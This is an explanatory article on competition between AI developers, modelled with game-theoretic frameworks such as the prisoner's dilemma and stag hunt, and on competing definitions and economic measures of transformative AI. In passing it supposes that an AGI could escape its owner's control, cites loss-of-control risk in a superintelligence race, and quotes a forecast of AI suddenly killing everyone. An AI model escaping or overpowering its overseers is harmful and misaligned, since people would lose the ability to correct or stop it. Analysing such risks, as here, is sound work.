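# Transformative AI and the argument that racing to build it erodes safety

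## Companies, states and the game theory of races

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Several companies and at least two governments are competing over AI that might have such an effect, and many researchers worry that the competition erodes safety. Their argument is roughly that whoever gets there first stands to gain a great deal and caution takes time, so each competitor has a reason to be less careful than it would be alone. All of them may then run risks that none of them wanted. Economists and political scientists have studied similar situations for decades, in research races between firms and arms races between states, and much of the vocabulary in the AI debate comes from that work.

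### The competitors in late 2026

American companies train the most capable publicly available models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead, and Meta, Amazon and SpaceXAI also compete. Their main foreign rivals are Chinese developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi, which mostly release open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run or alter the system. How far behind they are depends on how the gap is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. In the spring, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, although the gap looked closer to two months on benchmarks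 that DeepSeek had selected. Neither comparison covers models that companies have not released.

The American and Chinese governments also have stakes in the race. The United States restricts China's access to high-end chips, and its 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) reports that simulated races developed between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that the heads of several leading American companies have since September spoken in favour of slowing the whole field down. Each of those companies is free to slow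 down by itself, and game theory can explain why they would rather do it together.

### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is whatever a developer spends to lower the chance that its systems cause serious harm. It includes money, computing power, staff and time, especially the weeks or months spent testing a model before release. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, also count the revenue a company gives up by not building a lucrative but dangerous product, and the performance it gives up by limiting a product, such as by capping the speed of a self-driving car.

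Outsiders rarely see these quantities, but Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic published its figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and added that it would expect them to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace, which comes close to admitting that its allocation depends on what its rivals do.

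The resources a developer devotes to safety can grow even as their share of its total resources falls. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Suppose a developer's total computing power quadruples in a year while the share for safety falls by half. Safety researchers then have twice as much computing power as before, but critics can truthfully say that the company has halved its commitment. Release frequency also matters. A company with 20 safety researchers that releases a major new model every twelve months has 240 researcher-months per model. If it doubles the team but releases a model every four months, it has 160, a third less. Claims that competition has raised or lowered safety investment are hard to assess until it is clear which of these quantities they refer to.

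The speed-safety trade-off, the extent to which safety slows a developer down, also depends partly on where the company gets the resources for safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking computing power from customers for extra safety work doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them.

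### External costs and hazard rates

Even a company without rivals can spend too little on safety. Askell and colleagues use the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Drivers who fear bad brakes will buy another car, so the maker has a commercial reason to protect them. It has less reason to protect pedestrians, who are not its customers, unless courts or regulators make it pay for their injuries. Economists call such harm to outsiders an external cost. Because a company cannot pay out more than it has, it may also treat a catastrophe as no worse than bankruptcy.

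When a disaster would hit every competitor, a developer that makes it more likely bears only part of the expected harm. Suppose two developers would each lose 100 units in a disaster, and one is considering a shortcut that raises the probability of disaster by one percentage point. The shortcut raises each developer's expected loss by 1 unit. The developer that takes it weighs only its own expected loss against the time saved, and ignores the losses to its rival and everyone else.

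Modellers describe risks that build up over time with a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard of 2% a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is $1 - e^{-0.02 \times 10}$, or about 18%. At 4% it is about 33%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard is zero as long as the most capable system stays within what safety research can handle. Once capability exceeds that level, widening the gap either raises the hazard or leaves it unchanged. If development pauses after that point, the danger remains until safety research catches up with the systems that already exist.

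### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the model to set out the case for racing, which they then criticise. In the table, restraining means keeping up safety investment and accepting the delay, and racing means cutting that investment to go faster. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

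| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint.

This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. A developer that stopped racing alone would see its payoff fall from 2 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. Both developers are therefore worse off in equilibrium than they would be under mutual restraint. The argument depends on the order of the payoffs more than on their exact values.

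### The stag hunt

Now let the two best payoffs change places, so that racing past a cautious rival is worth 3 and mutual restraint is worth 4.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to bring down a stag but can each catch a hare alone. A now prefers to restrain if B restrains, but still prefers to race if B races. There are two Nash equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both race, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other.

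Let $p$ be the probability A assigns to B restraining. A's expected payoff is $4p$ from restraint and $3p + 2(1 - p) = p + 2$ from racing, so restraint is better when $p$ is above two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs are $3p$ from restraint and $2p + 2$ from racing. Racing is better at every probability, so a developer has reason to race even if it trusts its rival completely.

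Katzke and Futerman (2024) use an example in *The Manhattan Trap* to show how a lack of trust can start a race. Suppose American officials think that building a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains, carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also see a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not, and they consider that outcome as bad as losing control, so they build. By the same reasoning, they would hold back if they were convinced that the chance of China building one was below 10%.

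### Enforcement and assurance

Escaping the prisoner's dilemma requires someone to change the payoffs, such as a regulator that fines any company that races. With a fine above 2, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine between 1 and 2 turns the game into a stag hunt, in which restraint is better only if the rival also holds back. With a fine of 1.5, for example, racing past a cautious rival is worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Weak enforcement can therefore help if the companies also have reason to trust each other.

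In a stag hunt, inspection can produce restraint without any change to the payoffs, because each side will hold back once it can see that the other is doing the same. Inspection alone would not help in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where proof that the rival is holding back does not reduce the incentive to race. Askell and colleagues conclude that the stag hunt is the easier problem, because any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, and the reverse is not true.

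A government can fine companies, but there is no government above the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise between states could change the payoffs when each believes its survival is at stake, which leaves verification as the way to sustain an agreement. Verification carries its own risk, because inspectors who can confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also learn things that threaten that state's security.

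Two developers can also escape the prisoner's dilemma if they face it repeatedly, because each can threaten to race in every later round if the other races once. A developer that cheats then gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in every later one, so restraint can hold as long as each side values the next round at least half as much as the current one. Each side must also be able to tell when the other has cheated. Askell and colleagues point out that safety investment comes in degrees, that agreements about it may be vague, and that a company may underinvest without meaning to.

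### Which game is it?

Writers on AI disagree about this, and much of the disagreement is about the payoff from racing while the other side holds back. Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence would bring such dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power that even the leader would prefer mutual restraint. That would make the race a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* also lowers the payoffs from racing, from 4 to 3 for racing alone and from 2 to 1 for mutual racing, and concludes that racing no longer dominates. But with those numbers, racing does exactly as well as restraint against a cautious rival and better against a racing one, so a player with the slightest doubt about its rival would still race. For assurance to work, racing alone has to be worth clearly less than restraining together.

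Two players in a race may both do better by being reckless than by being careful, in which case there is no dilemma between them. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are always careful earn 59 each on average, and two who are always reckless earn 68 each if no disaster strikes. Both therefore do better by being reckless together when the risk of disaster is below about 13%. Game theorists call this situation a deadlock. The competitors have no common interest in stopping, although the public may still suffer.

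Decisions within the same rivalry may have different game structures. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This seems plausible, since a company might gladly adopt a testing standard if its rivals did, yet still refuse to give up a lead.

### Patent races and arms races

In a patent race, several firms work towards one invention, and the first to finish takes the prize. The losers can then turn to something else. Economists have modelled such contests since the late 1970s. Fudenberg and Koh trace the work from early models of how market structure affects the speed of research to later ones in which firms watch each other's progress, leapfrog each other, or become discouraged when they fall behind. In those models, research did not expose all the firms to a common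 disaster.

An arms race has no finish line. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships for more than a decade before 1914, and no single ship could have won the race, because what mattered was the relative size of their fleets. Fear drives much of the competition. A state may arm only to protect itself, but its neighbour sees the weapons and not the motive, and arms in response. A firm that falls far behind in a patent race may give up, but a state that falls behind in an arms race may try harder or, as Katzke and Futerman warn, try to disrupt its rival's programme before it is too late.

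AI companies could also be in what Askell and colleagues call a perpetual race, competing to stay ahead with no finish line. A leader with a comfortable margin then has less reason to trade safety for speed than one with a rival close behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve the word "race" for competition with a defined goal, so they do not count competition over GDP as a race. The goal they suggest for AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its owner to dominate everyone else.

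Whether the leader in a race to transformative AI would gain a decisive military advantage depends on how the technology arrives. Katzke and Futerman observe that if it spread gradually through economies, as the machinery of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up, and the leader would not necessarily gain such an advantage. A sudden leap to superintelligence might provide one. It would also weaken the threat of retaliation, which can restrain rivals who compete repeatedly, because a competitor that expects to win outright does not expect to face retaliation later.

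## What "transformative AI" means

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, adopted the term "transformative AI" in 2016, as it prepared to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained that the organisation cared about how many people AI might affect and how deeply. It wanted a term that left aside other debates, such as whether a machine could be conscious. Karnofsky looked for the most significant developments in history to use as a benchmark for scale, and chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

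### Karnofsky's two definitions

Under the rough definition, AI counts as transformative if it brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the one that followed the invention of farming or the rise of industry. Since this leaves a great deal to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with three alternative tests. AI is transformative if it passes at least one of them:

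- Science: the AI could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, without human help, and people later come to credit that technology as the main driver of such a transition.
- Jobs: the AI could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, unaided and for about what human workers would cost.
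- AI-centred technology: surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself.

The science test is about what AI could do alone. Human scientists might still work with it, and together they might make faster progress than AI would by itself. Karnofsky included the condition that AI could work unaided to clearly distinguish transformative AI from the AI of 2016, which could not do substantial research without human help.

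The date in the jobs test matters because the work people do changes over time. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) points out that machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. People moved on to other tasks, so the tasks covered by an undated test such as "AI can do 80% of human work" would keep changing.

Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but neither implies the other. AI could pass the jobs test without causing a transition if governments forbade its use or people insisted on human teachers and nurses. It could also pass the science test while humans did the work. For example, engineers might develop cheap fusion power and transform the world economy at a time when an AI system could have developed it alone but nobody had asked it to. The AI would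 have the required ability, but it would not have caused the transition.

AI could also meet the rough definition without passing any of the three tests. For example, it might take over work that earned 40% of world wages in 2016 and speed up research that it could not do alone. If these effects together changed society as much as industrialisation did, the AI would be transformative under the rough definition. But it would fail the tests for jobs and science, and no single AI-centred technology would have been the main driver.

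### How large a change

Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who came across the rough definition misunderstood it. Muehlhauser attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. People who use the phrase generally count steam power as the first revolution, electricity and mass production as the second, and computers as the third. A fourth revolution in that series might be no larger than the arrival of the computer.

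To show what Open Philanthropy had in mind, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history: life expectancy, GDP per person, extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in democracies. Muehlhauser's longer essay *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* gives the figures. World GDP per person stayed between about $90 and $200, in 1990 prices, from ancient times until 1800. It reached $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Average life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialisation, and has since risen by about 36 years.

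On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Muehlhauser thinks even a universal cure for cancer would probably matter far less than AI that could automate most human labour.

Muehlhauser assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution caused all of these gains, but called the assumption "quite plausibly wrong". Most of the growth in income came long after 1760 to 1830, the period in which historians usually place Britain's industrial revolution. World GDP per person rose by roughly half between 1800 and 1850, and almost tenfold during the twentieth century. AI that matched only the first seventy years of industrialisation would therefore have had a modest effect on world income by the end of that period.

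### Irreversible change and its three levels

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone considered Karnofsky's comparison still too vague and other definitions no clearer. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, for example, had used "transformative AI" for AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which would include any general-purpose chatbot. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone instead looked for something that technological transformations have in common, and settled on practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo.

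Technologies can produce such change in at least two ways. People may come to depend on them, as they have on electricity, so that removing them would disrupt hospitals and trade and probably kill many people. A technology may also change incentives permanently. Now that states know how to build nuclear weapons, great powers have to take these weapons into account when they consider war with each other.

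A change can be irreversible without being large. The QWERTY keyboard, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone discuss, has survived since the 1870s because so many people are used to it and so many machines are built for it, but a different arrangement of keys would hardly have changed history. They therefore distinguish three levels of change, based also on how many parts of life a change affects and how extreme it is.

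| Level | Practically irreversible change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons' effect on warfare |
| Transformative | In most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Equally broad, and extreme enough to alter measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

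Only the radical level matches Karnofsky's rough definition. Someone using the middle level can call AI transformative while expecting a change no larger than electrification, so two people who both use the word may expect changes that differ in size by an order of magnitude.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also define each level by the potential for change, because nobody can be certain in advance what a technology will do. Karnofsky's rough definition, by contrast, requires the transition to actually happen.

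Governments would have some warning if AI passed through the lower levels first. Past technologies have followed no firm rule. Steam power began with limited uses and later helped remake the economy, while nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading directly to broader change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that radically transformative AI could arrive without these intermediate steps, and that preparing for it would then be a very different task.

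### Definitions by economic growth

Forecasters need something they can measure and date, and many use economic growth. In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that makes growth ten times faster. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) used nearly the same threshold, calling growth of 30% a year "explosive". World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900.

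At a constant annual growth rate $g$, an economy doubles in $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years, which is about 23 years at 3% and 2.6 years at 30%. These growth thresholds require the change to be fast, which Karnofsky's definitions do not. A transition as large as industrialisation could meet his rough definition even if it took two centuries and growth never approached 30%.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set a lower threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all inputs combined, including labour and machinery. If its average growth were 1% a year, the threshold would be 3% to 5%, and growth at that rate would double productivity in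 14 to 23 years instead of 70.

Mainstream forecasts fall well short of explosive growth. Cunningham (2025) lists a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025) note in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over a decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns a range of such predictions into scenarios for world GDP. The doubling times below follow from the scenarios' growth rates.

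| Scenario or threshold | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend in *The economic alignment problem* | 2.07% | 34 years |
| AI adds 1.25% to output over ten years | 2.19% | 32 years |
| AI adds 7% to output over ten years | 2.74% | 26 years |
| Growth climbs to 18% by 2045 | 18% | 4.2 years |
| Davidson's explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |

The scenarios in which AI adds 1.25% or 7% would be worth trillions of dollars, but they barely change the doubling time. A company could make a fortune from AI in either scenario without AI being transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

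Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define the term by the mechanism behind growth. In their account, AI is transformative if it lets capital, such as machines and computers, replace labour closely enough to drive growth on its own. At present an extra machine is of limited use without people to work with it, so a shortage of labour holds back growth. In the simplest case where machines can fully replace people, output is

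$$Y = AK + BL,$$

where $K$ is the stock of capital, $L$ is the number of workers, $B$ is the output of one worker, and $A$ is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose each machine can build half of another machine a year and society reinvests 40% of its output. Ignoring wear and tear, growth then approaches $0.4 \times 0.5$, or 20% a year, with no further inventions. The share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero, because the number of machines keeps growing and the number of workers does not.

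Land and other natural resources could slow this down. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which natural resources receive a fixed 5% of income and everything else can accumulate. Long-run growth is then the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income going to whatever cannot accumulate. If capital now receives 33% of income, that share is 67% today and would be 5% after full automation. With technology improving by 1% a year, growth would rise from about 1.5% to 20%. Once machines can do all the work, a fairly standard growth model therefore produces roughly the tenfold acceleration that Cotra and Davidson discuss.

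Growth figures can also miss important changes. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe research on how GDP statistics overlook free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. More seriously, growth figures can fail to warn of a catastrophe. *The economic alignment problem* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. That would be a larger transition than the industrial revolution, but it would not show up in growth figures in time.

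### AGI, superintelligence and other neighbouring terms

"Transformative AI" refers to AI's effects, according to the AI Alignment Forum's entry *Transformative AI*, whereas "AGI", "superintelligence" and "high-level machine intelligence" describe what a system can do. People often use "transformative AI" and "AGI" interchangeably. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks humans can. Superintelligence goes far beyond that. High-level machine intelligence, a term from surveys of AI researchers, is AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

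Karnofsky expected that any of the three would probably pass the jobs test, and would therefore probably be transformative. But a transformative system need not pass that test. An AI system might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments so well that technology advanced as fast as it did during the industrial revolution, and still be unable to run a shop. Cotra thought that a transformative system could be somewhat less capable than a human overall, with large gaps in some areas and superhuman ability in others. Cotra also allowed that many specialised systems might have a transformative effect together, even if none would alone.

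Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt a definition of a general-purpose technology as one that starts with much room for improvement and eventually has wide use, many applications and many effects on other industries. Steam engines and computers are standard examples. The definition sets no minimum size for the effects, so AI could easily become a general-purpose technology without being transformative. A single weapon could in principle transform the world without having many uses.

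Some economists have recently used "transformative AI" to describe what AI can do rather than its effects. Agrawal and colleagues asked the contributors to a 2025 conference to assume something like a "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and means millions of systems that match the brightest people in almost every cognitive field and work 10 to 100 times faster. *Transformative AI and Firms*, a chapter from the resulting volume, likewise starts from assumed capabilities. This approach lets economists study whether transformative AI would transform the economy, which would be true by definition if the term referred to economic effects.

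### Four hard cases

A government could use AI to interpret every camera feed, phone call and bank transfer in its territory. A system that did only this would be nowhere near AGI. Karnofsky used a leap in surveillance as an example of how narrow AI might be transformative, but added that it would depend on the details. Better crime detection would not be enough. The case would be much stronger if such systems made dictatorship permanent across much of the world, although economic growth might not rise at all. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give AI surveillance as an example of narrowly transformative technology, but concede that it could have wider effects if it led to lasting authoritarian rule.

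Suppose a company builds an AGI and every government forbids its use. As long as the ban holds, the AGI causes no transition, so it does not meet the rough definition. It may still pass the jobs test, which requires only that AI be able to do the work at a reasonable cost. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone would presumably place it at the radical level, since they count potential effects. The difference matters for safety because a system's abilities can make it dangerous before anyone puts it to economic use, and even if no one ever does. For example, thieves could steal the AGI, or it could escape its owner's control.

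Electricity changed almost every part of daily life, and no government could now abolish it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone still place it at the middle level, because they see no break in the long-run measures of human progress as sharp as the one that came with industrialisation. Their verdict depends on how much economic growth one credits to electricity. World GDP per person rose far more in the century after electrification began than in the century before it. Electricity comes close to Karnofsky's standard if it caused most of that rise, but not if electrification was a late stage of a process that coal and steam began. A similar argument could arise over AI, which relies on chips, data centres and the internet.

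Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare and relations between great powers, but most people's work and daily lives went on much as before. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use them as their main example of a narrowly transformative technology. A large nuclear war might well cause a change as big as the industrial revolution, in the opposite direction, so whether nuclear weapons meet Karnofsky's definition again depends on whether potential effects count. The United States and the Soviet Union still raced to build them. Rivals can evidently sacrifice a good deal of safety for a technology that is not transformative in Karnofsky's sense, as long as it affects the balance of power between them.

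### Knowing only afterwards

The main weakness of a term defined by effects is that nobody can confirm it applies until the effects have arrived. The industrial revolution was hard to recognize while it was happening. In 1830, its usual end date, world income per person had barely begun to rise, and some economic historians find that steam power had so far added little to British growth. The name became standard only after the historian Arnold Toynbee lectured on the subject in the early 1880s. Karnofsky's science test has the same weakness, because it depends on which technology people eventually credit with the transition.

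Open Philanthropy's staff tried to work around this. Muehlhauser explained that they did not necessarily expect the full effects of AI within their forecast period, only that the effects might by then be more or less "locked in". This allows an earlier date for transformative AI, but forecasters must judge whether its effects can still be stopped instead of observing them. People who disagree about how hard AI is to regulate will also disagree about when its effects are locked in.

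Cotra instead forecast when developers could afford the computing power to train a single model that would be transformative if people used copies of it everywhere. A model would qualify if adding it to the economy of the time would double output within a couple of years. Cotra acknowledged that transformative AI could arrive earlier, if several specialised systems did the job together, or later, if developers had enough computing power but lacked suitable data. This approach gives forecasters something definite to estimate, but it assumes that a certain level of ability would produce the economic effect.

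In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose watching many indicators and doubt that any has a sharp threshold. Some, such as productivity and workers' share of income, record effects that have already happened. Others, such as share prices and long-term interest rates, may move earlier because they reflect what investors expect. But investors can be wrong, so a boom in AI shares is poor evidence that a new industrial revolution has begun. Because there is no agreed test that works in advance, people can disagree about whether the same systems already qualify as transformative.

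Companies cannot aim for a point that historians will identify only decades later, which is a problem for the idea of a race to transformative AI. They can see how capable their systems are and how customers, investors and governments respond, so in practice they race towards abilities they expect to be transformative, and they may not expect the same ones. A company that thinks automating AI research will decide the race has reason to hurry towards that point, while a rival that expects AI to spread slowly through the economy has less to lose by arriving second.

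## How the term is used, and whether today's AI meets it

People can apply the term "transformative AI" with certainty only in hindsight, so it is awkward for anyone who has to act now. Some still find it useful because they need only a rough idea of scale. Grantmakers use it to decide what to fund, economists have built a research programme on it, and Anthropic put it in its mission statement, but governments mostly use other terms.

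### Grantmaking and forecasting

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, required applicants to address AI's impacts on the scale of "transformative AI". A study of bias in hiring software, for example, would probably have been ineligible. The organisation usually prefers to start new grantees at between $200,000 and $2 million a year, so the definition affects where a good deal of money goes.

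EA Funds, which distributes donations, has named a fund after the term. For now, its Transformative AI Fund will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where AI is involved. Coefficient Giving has since used the term in global health. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a June funding call, worth $10–30 million, for work to ensure that advances in AI improve health, especially in poorer countries. Here the term refers more to the conditions in which health programmes may soon have to operate than to a catastrophe.

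Forecasts affect how much money goes to AI. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that AI would probably have been a focus for Open Philanthropy anyway, but that it ranked so high because transformative AI had a real chance of arriving within 20 years.

### Economics

Brynjolfsson and colleagues listed nine "grand challenges" for the economics of transformative AI, including growth, the distribution of income, decision-making power and safety risks. Much of this research starts by assuming the technology exists. For example, Pascual Restrepo argues in the conference volume edited by Agrawal and colleagues that wages may converge on the cost of the computing power needed to replace people.

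*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic's research institute published in September, starts from the present instead. It models three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. The results depend mainly on how much work AI can affect, how widely people use it for that work, how much more productive it makes them, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them.

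| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in office and professional jobs compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other jobs compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
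| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues describe AI as transformative only in the extreme scenario, and even there growth is about half of Davidson's threshold for "explosive" growth. In the modest scenario, productivity is 0.7% higher by 2030, close to the 0.71% that Acemoglu expects over ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. The paper's title therefore uses "transformative AI" more as the name of a field of study than as a prediction.

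In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third. Workers as a whole therefore earn about what they would have earned without AI, and nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. That gives some idea of what the companies are competing for. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it can't be used to estimate the harm the competition might cause.

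### Company documents

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, states that the company's mission is to "ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". This wording assumes that the transition will happen. The goal is the world's safety, so Anthropic could in principle lose the race and still see its mission accomplished.

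Anthropic's legal purpose differs from its mission. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, the purpose is to develop and maintain "advanced AI" responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Anthropic has to balance this purpose against its shareholders' interests. "Advanced AI" has no threshold, so the obligation plausibly covers the models Anthropic sells today, whether or not they are transformative. Unlike the mission, the legal purpose also refers to developing the technology.

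OpenAI's 2018 charter is about AGI, but some readers don't distinguish AGI from transformative AI. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists "AGI", "transformative AI" and "superintelligence" as names for the same powerful AI.

### Government texts

Officials mostly say "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models of the time. On 22 September 2026, the Dutch government released a joint statement on frontier AI by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the signatories want companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They also suggest a new international body that would bring states together when AI's capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France,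 Japan and India did not sign.

American lawmakers also favour the word "frontier". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) mentions a FRONTIER Act before Congress. The White House, however, called its new AI task force the Super Intelligence Force.

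Policymakers can use the term "frontier AI" to support quite different policies. In June 2026, three months before the Dutch government published the call for control, two members of the Dutch parliament, Klos and Dassen (2026), asked the government in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* to help Europe develop its own frontier models, so that access would not depend on decisions made elsewhere. The Dutch government's *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026), from July, comes closer to the idea of transformative AI, but the term "AI transition" does not specify how large the change will be.

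The choice of term affects what a rule would cover.

| Term | A rule would apply when | It could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | A developer trains or releases one of the most capable models | Older or weaker systems in wide use |
| AGI | A system can do roughly all human cognitive tasks | Narrow systems for surveillance, weapons or hacking |
| Superintelligence | A system greatly exceeds humans in nearly all domains | Every system now on sale |
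| Transformative AI | AI changes society as much as industrialisation did | Dangers that come before the change |

Regulators can measure computing power and test a model before its release, but they can't measure how much it will change history, which is a good reason to keep "transformative AI" out of legislation. "Frontier AI" also has a weakness as a legal term, because the models it refers to keep changing. An open-weight model recently matched a leading American model's score after 93 days, so a rule that covered only the best models might stop applying to a dangerous ability just as it became available to everyone. A fixed computing-power threshold like California's avoids this problem, unless developers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing power.

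Rules about releasing models also do little about gradual changes, such as thousands of employers each hiring fewer people. Governments are starting to study these changes separately. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that Britain has set up an AI Economics Institute, chaired by the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, to model AI's effects on the whole economy.

### The science test

To pass Karnofsky's science test, AI must be able to do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that people later credit with a transition. AI's best results so far are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and a computer has checked every step. Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the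 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end.

AI sometimes needs no such guidance. Computer scientists commonly assumed that 3-SAT, a well-known logic problem, takes exponentially long to solve, an assumption called the exponential time hypothesis. In October, an internal Claude model working without human input found the core of an algorithm that refutes it, as Anthropic reported in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

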